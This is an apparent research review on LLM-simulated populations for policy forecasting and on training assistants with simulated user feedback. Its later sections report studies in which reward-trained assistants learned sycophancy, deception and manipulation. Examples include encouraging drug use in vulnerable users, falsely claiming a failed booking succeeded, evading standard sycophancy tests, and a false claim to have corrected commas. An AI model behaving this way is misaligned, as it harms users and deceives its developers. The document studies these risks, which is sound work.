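A correct answer needed only the right direction, and the researchers removed the figures from conclusions that stated the size of an effect. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, which is a low bar because economists usually test things they expect to work and journals tend to publish clear effects. Always choosing the hoped-for result would probably score much higher. Comparing that score with the 78 percent would show how much of the model's accuracy reflects knowledge of how people behave.

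The method got 71 percent of the conclusions right almost every time and 18 percent wrong almost every time, so repeating a question and taking the majority answer would correct few errors. Chen and colleagues link the failures to ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is thin. When GPT-4o reasoned first, topic and emotional tone together explained less than 2 percent of the variation in its accuracy, which could easily be chance. A ministry therefore can't tell from the subject of its question whether the model is likely to get it wrong.

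Some of the results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Chen and colleagues find it reassuring that the model, whose training cutoff was October 2023, did better on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. But economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so many of the 2024 results were probably online before the cutoff.

### Forecasting from the plan

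In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested whether models could forecast the size of effects when given only the plans that economists had registered for their studies. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. To avoid testing models on results they might have seen in training, Vivalt searched for the first public trace of each result, including talks, abstracts and press reports, and had each model forecast only results that came out after its cutoff. The search was useful, because models did recall some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded for earlier disclosures.

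The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting no effect and 0.035 for using the average effect in the other papers. Part of that error comes from chance variation in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract it, Astra's squared error was 62 percent lower than that of the no-effect forecast. The slope of reported effects against Astra's forecasts was 0.86, where 1 would mean no systematic exaggeration. GPT-4 exaggerated much more, overstating effects in survey experiments by a factor of about two.

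These models' uncertainty estimates were also somewhat informative. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, and for five of the six models, the range contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

Vivalt asked the models to predict the effects directly, without simulating people, much as Anthis and colleagues recommend. The sample favours well-described studies, since only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans could be matched to a usable result and passed the later checks. Almost all of the studies were randomised trials, in which some people get a treatment while laws, prices and most other people's behaviour stay as they were. The two exceptions examined real policies, school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food aid, but two studies are too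 few to show how well models forecast the effects of policies in general.

### Simulated shoppers and a delivery trial

A ministry that wants to know how different people would react, and why, might still prefer a simulated population to a single number. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such a population with real shoppers. In their trial, an online retailer added new features to its faster delivery options in some American postal regions but not in others. Over about two months, the features reduced same-day delivery's share of orders by 0.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then simulated more than 15,000 customers choosing delivery options for a sample of past orders.

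| Basis of the estimate | Change in same-day share, in basis points |
|---|---|
| Real customers, full trial | −60 |
| Simulated customers, uncorrected | −350 |
| Real customers in 10% of regions | −57 |
| Simulation corrected with those regions, applied to the rest | −65 |
| Real customers in the first week | −37 |
| Simulation corrected with the first week | −41 |
| Real customers on the first day | −17 |
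| Simulation corrected with the first day | −24 |

The uncorrected simulation predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but its estimate of the size was off by a factor of almost six. Zhang and colleagues corrected it by reweighting the simulated choices until the totals matched the real shares in the data they had allowed themselves to use. Putting the real shares in the prompt worked badly. The estimate became a rise of 4 basis points, probably because one option accounted for 97 percent of orders and the model learned to choose it nearly every time.

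The simulation's regional forecast of −65 was close to the actual −60, but the retailer would have come closer, at −57, by assuming that the other regions would respond like the ones it had tested. The simulation may have helped with precision. The full trial had a margin of error of 8 basis points, and a trial in a tenth of the regions would normally have a margin about √10 times as large, or 25. The corrected simulation had a margin of 10. If that margin is right, the simulation saved the retailer a lot of testing.

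The first-day result gives a reason to doubt such margins. Zhang and colleagues present the corrected simulation's estimate of −24 basis points as an improvement on the −17 from real customers alone. It is closer to the full trial's −60, but the correction recovered only 7 of the missing 43 basis points. It also made the estimate look more precise than it was. The 95 percent interval ran from −43 to +9 for real customers on the first day, and from −26 to −22 for the corrected simulation. To calculate the second interval, the researchers repeatedly resampled the simulated customers and refitted the correction, but used the same day of human data each time. The interval therefore leaves out the chance variation in that day's data, which was the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

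Both first-day intervals exclude −60, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. The effect on real customers seems to have grown during the trial, while the simulated customers could not get used to the new features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a forecaster would have to separate the effect of people's adaptation from the effects of holidays and new customers. A ministry that corrected its simulated drivers using data from the first week of a carbon tax would face the same difficulty, and its simulation would mostly reproduce how drivers behaved that week.

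Across the two tests, the simulator had to predict results for other regions and later dates, but only for delivery features that real customers had already tried. The results therefore don't show whether the correction would still work if those features changed.

### Three simulated societies

Policy simulation is harder because it is supposed to show what would happen under rules nobody has tried. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, the source of the ministry's carbon-tax question, simulates how people in the United Arab Emirates moved around during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, simulate infections and employment in New York. *LLM Economist* simulates American workers' responses to income tax. The table lists the data each one used.

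| | Fitted to | Held out | Changed policy compared with real behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, pandemic | Mobility, April 2020 to March 2021 | Mobility from October 2021 | No, checked for plausibility |
| New York, pandemic | Infections and unemployment, December 2020 to April 2021 | The next 16 weeks of infections and 80 weeks of employment | No |
| United States, income tax | Incomes in 2023 | No human data | No |

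In the Emirates simulation, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite played ten people. Given the date and a score from 0 to 100 for the strictness of the rules, it estimated how likely each person was to do things such as go to work or visit shops. For each of six activities, two fitted numbers then converted the average probability into a forecast of movement. On the held-out dates, the average error was 20.7 percent lower than that of a standard statistical method. This advantage came entirely from workplaces, where the statistical method was off by 70 points and the simulation by 8. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error would have been 18 percent higher than the statistical method's. The paper also names a much simpler baseline, carrying the last observed figure forward, but gives no scores for it.

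The researchers tested a changed policy by altering the strictness score for 15 April 2020. At the actual score of 90, 93 percent of simulated people stayed at home, compared with 73 percent at 60 and 95 percent at 100. The researchers count this as a success because stricter rules kept more people at home and the increase levelled off. But a result of 83 percent at a score of 60 would have passed the same check, and the ten-point difference could decide whether hospitals coped. The researchers do say that the exercise establishes plausibility and not causal effects. The fitted numbers are also a problem because they link the model's output to how people moved under one set of pandemic rules, and Lucas warned that this kind of relationship might change with the rules.

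### Fatigue in a sentence

In work first circulated in 2024, Chopra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers. The model's age makes the simulation mainly of historical interest now, but it remains a good example of how hard it is to say where adaptation comes from. To avoid querying the model millions of times, the researchers asked it about each combination of characteristics, such as age and income, and drew individual decisions from the resulting probabilities. In each prompt, they gave the number of local cases, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment, and asked whether the person would isolate and whether they would work.

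The approach forecast better than fixed handwritten rules, with squared error 40 percent lower for unemployment and 97 percent lower for infections. Some adaptation did arise inside the simulation, because the case numbers in each prompt came from the simulation's earlier weeks. More infections could lead more simulated people to isolate, which would reduce later infections.

The researchers then cite the Lucas critique and ask what would have happened if the Delta wave had come later, when people were tired of restrictions. To simulate this "pandemic fatigue", they added 30 weeks to the prompt's figure for the time since the pandemic began. The simulated people became less willing to isolate, and infections rose.

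The prompt didn't tell anyone to feel tired, so the direction of that response came from GPT-3.5. But none of the simulated people had experienced the extra 30 weeks, and someone who had isolated throughout would get the same sentence in the prompt as someone who had never isolated. The model may have learned from news coverage that compliance falls as a pandemic goes on. The researchers also knew that fatigue had mattered, so they knew to include the length of the pandemic in the prompt. An official in early 2020 would have had to guess that it was relevant.

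Fitting the simulation to past infections can hide mistakes about behaviour. In a hypothetical example, the number of new infections each infected person causes is a contact rate multiplied by the share of people who don't isolate.

| | Real city | Simulated city |
|---|---|---|
| People isolating at first | 50% | 75% |
| Contact rate | 2 | 4 |
| New infections per case | 2 × 0.50 = 1.0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
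| People isolating after fatigue | 40% | 65% |
| New infections per case | 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 |

The model overstates isolation, and the fitting process compensates by doubling the contact rate, so the simulated city matches the real one perfectly at first. The model also correctly predicts that fatigue reduces isolation by 10 percentage points. But it predicts twice the real increase in infections, because the contact rate is still doubled.

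### Workers who follow a formula

In *LLM Economist*, which claims to mitigate the Lucas critique, Llama 3.1 8B plays up to 100 workers and the planner who taxes them. The workers do change their weekly hours when tax rates change, but the researchers wrote most of that response themselves. In the simpler version, every worker tries to maximise

u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ·l^δ

where c is income after tax, l is hours worked, and η, ψ and δ are fixed numbers. Take the easiest case, with η = 0, an hourly wage s, a flat tax rate τ and no rebate. The best choice of hours is then

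l = [(1 − τ)s / (ψδ)]^(1/(δ−1))

so if workers keep 1 percent more of their wages, they work about 1/(δ − 1) percent more. With δ = 3 that is half a percent, and with δ = 5 it is a quarter. Whoever chooses δ has chosen how strongly people respond to tax, which is what a finance ministry would want the simulation to find out.

The prompts even help the simulated workers find the best answer. One includes the statement that cutting hours has lowered the worker's utility, so hours are too low and must go up. The simulation came closer to the maximum social welfare with a stronger model, reaching 98 percent of it with GPT-4o and 90 percent with Llama. This is evidence that the stronger model calculates better, an ability real taxpayers may not share.

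Economists who model individual choice also write down what people want, but they try to estimate numbers like δ from how people responded to real tax changes. *LLM Economist* matches its workers' incomes to census data but doesn't match their responses to any data. In a second version, the language model also classifies each worker as satisfied or dissatisfied with their taxes, but the persona prompts already contain much of the answer. An entrepreneur's prompt, for instance, includes the claim that higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". The paper reports that its tax schedule improves social welfare by 93 percent over current American rates. That result depends on the formula and the personas, and the paper used no data on real workers' responses that could have contradicted it.

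### What separate answers leave out

A simulator that predicted exactly how each driver would react to a higher petrol price could still get the effect of a carbon tax wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tax would add 10 percent to the pump price, and that drivers, asked one at a time, would drive 5 percent less in response. If they all did so, demand for petrol would fall and sellers might cut their prices. The pump price might then rise by only 7 percent, and driving would fall by 3.5 percent.

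People also affect one another. If every ten drivers who give up their cars persuade three others to do the same, and those three persuade others at the same rate, about 14 drivers give up their cars in total (10 ÷ (1 − 0.3)). But emptier roads make driving more pleasant, which may tempt some people back. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the ministry can't assume that separate answers are always too high or always too low.

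The measured response to the tax also depends on timing. If the government announces the tax six months ahead, drivers may fill their tanks the week before it starts, and petrol sales in the first month will make its effect look larger than it is. Others will buy a more efficient car early, like the firms in Lucas's example that buy equipment before a tax credit ends. After the tax begins, people learn which bus routes work and replace their cars over several years. A simulator that is run once for each person, under the new price, leaves out these early and gradual responses.

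*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) makes a related complaint about simulations that consist of agents exchanging messages. Many policies work by changing what people can do, what they see or what it costs them. A government might, for example, audit more tax returns. If a simulation has no audits, its builder can only add a sentence to the prompt saying that audits have become more common, and the result will depend on how the model interprets that sentence. A simulation also can't show responses that its rules forbid. Horton and colleagues' simulated employers had to hire someone, so they couldn't respond to a higher minimum wage by hiring no one.

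Forecasts can themselves change behaviour. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast that traffic will fall by f percent, and that some drivers then keep their cars because they expect clear roads. If the actual fall is

12 − 0.5f

then a secret forecast of 12 percent would be correct, but publishing it would reduce the fall to 6 percent. The only forecast that stays correct once people have read it is 8 percent, because 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8. To find it, the ministry would have to simulate people who have read the forecast, and know how many of them would believe it. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, notes that firms and workers already act on forecasts, when they decide whether to invest or retrain, and that overconfident ones can cause sharp market reactions.

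### Scoring forecasts of real rule changes

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, a collection of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, to compare policy forecasts with later events. A model is given only information from before the decision and predicts outcomes such as whether the policy will pass and which groups it will affect. A single prompt with concrete precedents worked better than dividing the task among several agents in all three model families tested. This is some evidence against adding simulated stakeholders for their own sake. But part of the scoring relies on what experts later wrote, so a model could do well on that part by predicting expert opinion without predicting what people did.

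*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test closer to the ministry's problem, using five rule changes in crowdsourced fact-checking, where members of the public write the fact-checks. A language model is given the new rule and the contributors' earlier activity, and estimates how many people will join, return and submit, both at first and in the long run. A conventional simulation turns these estimates into forecasts. The researchers adjust the simulation to match observed activity up to a cutoff date, then leave it unchanged and compare its forecasts with what contributors did afterwards. Because the method separates first reactions from lasting ones, it can represent the kind of drift that the delivery simulation missed. If the cutoff falls after a rule change, though, the simulation is adjusted using people's first reactions, and a ministry still deciding on a tax would have no such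 data.

A ministry could run a stricter test by filing its forecast with an outside body before a tax law passes, along with a forecast of no change and an economist's conventional estimate. Introducing the tax in some regions first would make the comparison more informative, because the other regions would show what happens without it.

### Who gets to simulate whom?

Whether a government should use a simulation depends on the government's purpose as well as the simulation's accuracy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a simulation of immigrants. Accuracy would help a government that used it to find the most effective way to deport people just as much as one that used it to design better housing or health services.

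Luo and colleagues propose that officials shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. The historical data that might confirm such a simulation can itself result from discrimination. If a group avoided a public service because staff treated its members badly, a simulator fitted to the records could represent them as not wanting the service. Luo and colleagues would keep these simulations out of significant policy decisions unless the builders had worked with the community to produce the data, checked the results against its members' experience and disclosed what the model couldn't capture.

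They also want the people being simulated to take part, including by helping to choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. Afterwards, those people should receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them. A record should show who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice, and the commissioning body shouldn't control the validation. An independent examiner of the Emirates simulation, for example, would probably have asked for the simplest baseline's missing scores.

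Luo and colleagues go too far in one of their requirements, which would count any disagreement between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. People know a great deal about their lives that officials don't, but they can still be wrong about what they will do. If drivers say they would give up their cars and the simulation predicts they wouldn't, the simulation may be right. The disagreement is a good reason to run a trial where one is possible.

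Sometimes no trial is possible and no data can exist yet. A city can't stage a disaster to see how a crowd reacts, and nobody has lived in an economy where AI does most office work. Lee argues that simulated people are attractive in these cases because researchers can place them in conditions that have never occurred, whereas ordinary estimates depend on conditions already observed. Vivalt similarly argues that where there is no trial, an AI forecast only has to be better than the human judgement officials would otherwise rely on. But nobody can check whether it is better in the cases where officials need it most. Lee accepts that simulated behaviour may reflect the model's quirks, and recommends using it mainly to generate and stress-test hypotheses.

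*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes emergency planners who worked with a simulation of 13,000 people for training and evacuation planning. They complained that their existing tools assumed a "blank human", with none of the social ties and meanings that affect real decisions. If a simulated family turned back to look for a missing child, the planners might notice a narrow stairwell where people would collide. They wouldn't need to know how many families would turn back, because they could measure the stairwell.

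## Training AI assistants on simulated feedback

A developer trains an assistant on simulated feedback by having it talk to a simulated user, scoring the conversation with a model or a program, and adjusting the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples of good answers.

Several recent studies use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The assistant attempts the same task several times, for example eight. In the standard version, each attempt then gets

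advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the assistant's replies from attempts with a positive advantage more likely and its replies from other attempts less likely. The updated assistant then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The score may be the simulated user's own rating, a grade from a separate model, or the result of an automatic check, such as whether the assistant changed the right order. Even with an automatic check, the simulated user affects what the assistant learns, because its messages determine what the assistant must handle.

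### How training magnifies an error

Unlike testing, training changes the assistant, making it more likely to give replies that score well, including those the simulator overrates. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an assistant gives either honest or flattering replies.

| | People's rating | Simulated rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Flattering reply | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

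If f is the share of replies that flatter, the average ratings are

people = 0.70 − 0.20f

simulation = 0.80 + 0.05f

In the logs, 5 percent of replies are flattering. People's average rating is 0.69 and the simulated average is 0.80, an error of about 0.11 that a developer might accept. But flattering replies get higher simulated ratings than other replies, so training makes them more common. Once every reply is flattering, people's average rating has fallen to 0.50 and the simulated average has risen to 0.85, so the error has grown to 0.35. The developer may see only the simulated rating during training.

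The simulator hasn't changed, and checking it against the old logs again would still give an error of 0.11. A simulator that overrated both kinds of reply by 0.25 would do much worse on that check, but training on it would favour honesty. An error that favours one kind of message is more dangerous, and Chen's simulated parents made this kind of error when they responded too warmly to sales pitches.

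Even a small gap in simulated ratings can change the assistant a great deal over many rounds if it consistently favors flattery. At the start, about a third of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one flattering reply. If a group contains exactly one, that reply's advantage is about 2.6 whether it scores 0.05 or 0.5 above the others, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's scores. Random variation in the scores would weaken this effect without necessarily eliminating it.

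### Does a more realistic simulator train a better assistant?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant (Qwen2.5-3B) with different simulated users. The role-playing simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to act like a user who puts in little effort and sometimes makes mistakes. The fine-tuned simulator was the same model trained on real users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Two other models scored every conversation, and the table converts their scores to a 0–100 scale.

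| | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Score with a simulator that neither had met | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People's preference over the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The last row comes from a study in which 283 people worked on writing tasks, such as a blog post or a personal statement. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants and chose one. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator (95 percent interval, 54 to 62 percent). The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator did no better than the untrained assistant.

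That second assistant had nevertheless gained 12 points with each of the two simulators it hadn't trained with. A developer who tested it only on those simulators would have expected people to like it better. Part of the gain may have come from learning what the judges reward, since the same two judges apparently graded both the training and test conversations. The simulated conversations also covered many more subjects than the human study did.

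Suh and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar simulators can serve as a practical stand-in for people. Their results support this for comparing two trained assistants, which the simulators ranked the same way people did, but not for deciding whether training has helped at all.

Some improvements to role-playing did help. The team also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users, each with a checklist. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time. This rose to 59.9 percent when each simulated conversation began with a real user's message, and to 61.3 percent when the simulated users also had varied personas. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4 percent of the time. Using a model with 32 billion parameters for that simulator raised this to 75.0 percent, but using a larger and newer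 model for role-playing made no clear difference. More capable models may write more fluently without behaving more like users.

The fine-tuned simulator could still become less realistic as the assistant's training continues. It learned how people react to ChatGPT, and a changing assistant may lead conversations into situations absent from those logs. To limit such errors, Suh and colleagues propose starting in the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but an assistant trained this way may not learn to ask a question whose benefit comes much later. The simulator may also have some of the look-ahead bias that outcome labels cause, because it works from a summary of each user's aim taken from the whole conversation.

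### Simulated users that rate each reply

A separate judge adds a lot of computation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, from October 2026, instead uses the private rating, from 1 to 5, that its simulated user gives each reply. Real users rarely say how satisfied they are, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer users' thoughts and ratings from WildChat conversations. In its labels, users criticized 14 percent of replies, praised 1 percent and reacted neutrally to the rest. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to produce both the ratings and the users' messages.

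The simulated ratings partly reflect what people think. On 909 conversations that people had also rated, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. A correlation of 0.4 is low enough that training could often favour replies that people wouldn't.

The researchers used the smallest of these simulators to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured how many WildBench checklist items the assistant satisfied.

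| Simulated user | Source of the score | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without ratings | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Using the fine-tuned simulator's own ratings instead of a judge cut the computation by 55 percent with no loss of quality. The table is weaker evidence that a realistic simulator matters, because all five trained assistants are within 1.7 points of one another. The researchers sampled replies three times but don't report repeating the training, and variation between training runs could easily produce differences of this size. With a separate judge, the fine-tuned simulator without ratings was only 0.8 points ahead of the prompted one.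 Suh's team found a gap of 4.9 points in a similar comparison, also with conversations that began with real messages. The two studies used different assistants, simulators and scoring, so it's unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

When the same model simulates the user and scores the replies, a confident but wrong reply that it accepts in conversation also gets a high score. A separate judge might catch the mistake.

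### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar simulators

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that can be difficult in realistic ways. They used 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies, and identified 13 behaviours, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements after the assistant has made progress, and refusing to clarify a request. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to show these behaviours at suitable moments.

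They then trained one assistant (Qwen3-8B) with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. A third version also received coaching from a model that read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then wrote advice about the assistant's previous reply. Training gave more weight to words that fitted the advice. Training covered five environments, which are sets of tasks with their own scoring rules. The researchers tested the assistants in those five environments and three others, using nine simulators that none of the assistants had trained with, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

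The assistant trained with MIMESIS scored higher overall than the one trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine simulators, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Coaching raised its average to 31.1. The table gives average scores over the nine simulators in the three unfamiliar environments, which use different scales.

| | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
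| IntentionGym | 174.6 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| TelepathyGym | 39.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| SearchGym | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

In IntentionGym, training with GPT-5.5 made the assistant worse than no training under seven of the nine simulators. Training with MIMESIS on the same tasks improved it, so the change of task alone doesn't explain the decline. In TelepathyGym, the choice of simulator made little difference.

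PersuadeGym, one of the original five environments, shows how a simulator can fail without producing an obviously wrong score. The assistant's task is to change the simulated user's opinion. In all 672 recorded turns, Claude Opus 5 refused to participate. The environment replaced each refusal with a stock sentence and gave the assistant zero, as if it had argued badly.

Phan and colleagues tested many more simulators than Suh's team but did not test any people. They acknowledge that models from different companies may share biases, so nine good results may not carry over to people.

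### A gain that carried over to people

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask useful questions before ordering an image. They started with a detailed description, hid some of the details and turned the rest into a short request. The simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's score was

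recovered share = total weight of the hidden details recovered ÷ total weight of all hidden details

where a detail's weight is its estimated importance to the result. For example, suppose the hidden details are a red car, a cat and evening light, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. An assistant that asks about the car and the cat, but not the light, scores 0.8. (The researchers found that weighting all details equally ranked the assistants in the same way.)

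In a preregistered study, 76 people used the assistants in 456 sessions to reproduce reference images. Training led to closer matches with fewer questions and in less time. The method used no recordings of people talking to assistants, so a simulator doesn't always need such data to be useful.

The simulated user's task was much easier here than in Suh's study, because it had to answer questions about a known description rather than react to a draft of a story as a person would. The score also depended on finding out what the user wanted, so the assistant couldn't raise it by being agreeable. But the participants had a fixed image to copy. The test would be harder with people who have only a vague idea and change it after seeing the first result.

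*LOGIGEN* (2026) applies the same principle to customer service. Like τ-bench, it scores the assistant by the final state of the company's database. The assistant can't raise that score directly by flattering simulated customers, but it could still come to depend on them giving their order numbers without being asked.

### Learning to manipulate

The risks are greater when an assistant is scored on the user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test conversations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways of getting approval.

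| Conversation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat is tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

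At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. One group had descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and approved when it encouraged them. The other rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were in the vulnerable group, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else good advice.

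Such targeting is hard to notice. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 20 randomly chosen transcripts has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little or not at all, and in the 2 percent case the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

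The experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers specified how the simulated users would react. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users if that group exists. The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. A newer model might recognise the harm more readily, or it might be better at identifying the users it can influence.

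A later incident makes the concern more plausible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering, which papers on sycophancy such as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still cite. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI traced the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward had weakened the main one, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The ratings came from real users, so a more accurate simulator wouldn't have prevented the problem.

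According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Abdulhai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make an assistant less deceptive, with a separate model scoring each turn of a conversation. The outcome of such training depends heavily on what the score rewards.

### Why use simulated feedback at all?

Real users can't easily provide enough feedback to train an assistant. Phan's team trained each assistant for 100 rounds, with 64 tasks per round and eight attempts at each task, for a total of 51,200 conversations of up to 16 turns. Many of these were with a partly trained assistant, and recorded conversations don't include users' reactions to each new version's replies.

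Simulated users can supply cases that are rare in logs of real conversations, such as a person in crisis who trusts the assistant too much. A developer could simulate a thousand such users and score the assistant on whether it directs them to help. But rare cases are also the hardest to check for realism, because there are few real conversations to compare them with.

The strongest argument for using simulated users is that a bad reply to one hurts nobody. Williams and colleagues point out that repeating their experiment on people could be unethical as well as expensive. It would mean letting a chatbot learn by trial and error which people it could encourage to take drugs. Their study is a good example of how simulation can improve safety, even though it is about the danger of simulated approval.

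### When approval and interests differ

Suppose that the simulator predicts people's approval perfectly. The assistant could still learn to act against their interests, because

simulated approval − interests = (simulated approval − real approval) + (real approval − interests)

A better simulator predicts people's real approval more accurately, but it doesn't change how far that approval differs from what is good for them.

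Phan and colleagues describe a conversation in which an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas to their sentences, when it had not. The learner thanked it. When models played the learner, MIMESIS also accepted the explanation, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash pointed out the mistake. MIMESIS was the more realistic user, but an assistant trained with it and scored on user satisfaction would be rewarded for a false explanation.

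The researchers limited the simulated user's private thoughts to things a user could notice, such as the wrong format or a missed instruction. This makes sense for predicting satisfaction, but a mistake that no ordinary user would spot has no effect on the simulator's rating of the reply.

One answer is to use a realistic simulator for the conversation and a better-informed judge for the score. Suh's judges saw a summary of the user's goal that the assistant didn't see. In the booking example, a developer could show the judge the error message, so that falsely claiming success would lower the score. This works when the simulation contains the relevant fact. It helps less when experts disagree about what would be good for the user, or when the user has a right to choose something the judge rates as unwise.

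The score can also be unrelated to the user's interests. In PersuadeGym, the assistant is rewarded for moving the simulated user towards an assigned position, whether or not that position is right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards don't guarantee that users benefit, particularly in persuasion tasks.

Some harms appear only after a conversation has ended. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that rewarding short-term approval can work against people's long-term interests. It describes reports of frightened or confused users whose chatbots kept affirming beliefs increasingly detached from reality, and who came to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for those beliefs. Those users might have rated each reply highly. A developer could ask a simulated user how things look a month later, but the answer would be a guess,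 because nobody has lived through that month.

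## Correcting simulated answers with human data

A ministry with 10,000 simulated citizens can also survey 1,000 real people and use their answers to correct the simulation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general way to do this with any source of cheap predictions. The model first predicts the answer of every real participant, as well as those of the 10,000 other citizens. The ministry then calculates

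corrected average = average simulated answer of the N other citizens + average of (human answer − simulated answer) for the n participants

Suppose 60 percent of the simulated citizens support a carbon tax. The model also predicts 60 percent support among the participants, but only 50 percent of them actually support it. The correction is −10 points, which lowers the estimate from 60 to 50 percent.

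The survey alone would have given the same figure. The simulation helps when the sample is slightly unrepresentative by chance. Suppose the model had predicted 62 percent support among the participants and 60 percent among everyone else. The ministry would then probably have surveyed a few too many supporters, and the corrected estimate would be 60 + (50 − 62) = 48 percent.

The 95 percent confidence interval is

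corrected average ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N)

where s² is the variance of the model's errors about individuals and v² is the variance of its answers. In large samples, the interval contains the true average at least 95 percent of the time, however bad the model is, because a bad model only makes the interval wider. In return, the participants and the simulated citizens must be random samples from the same population, answering under the same conditions, and the model can't have learned from the participants' answers.

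### Why 90 percent accuracy isn't enough

Many researchers skip the correction and argue that their simulation is accurate enough without it, an approach Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation. A researcher shows that a model reproduces human results in one setting, such as a trust game, and then treats its answers in a related setting as if people had given them. The alternative is statistical calibration, which includes prediction-powered inference. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploratory work, such as choosing which experiment to run, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

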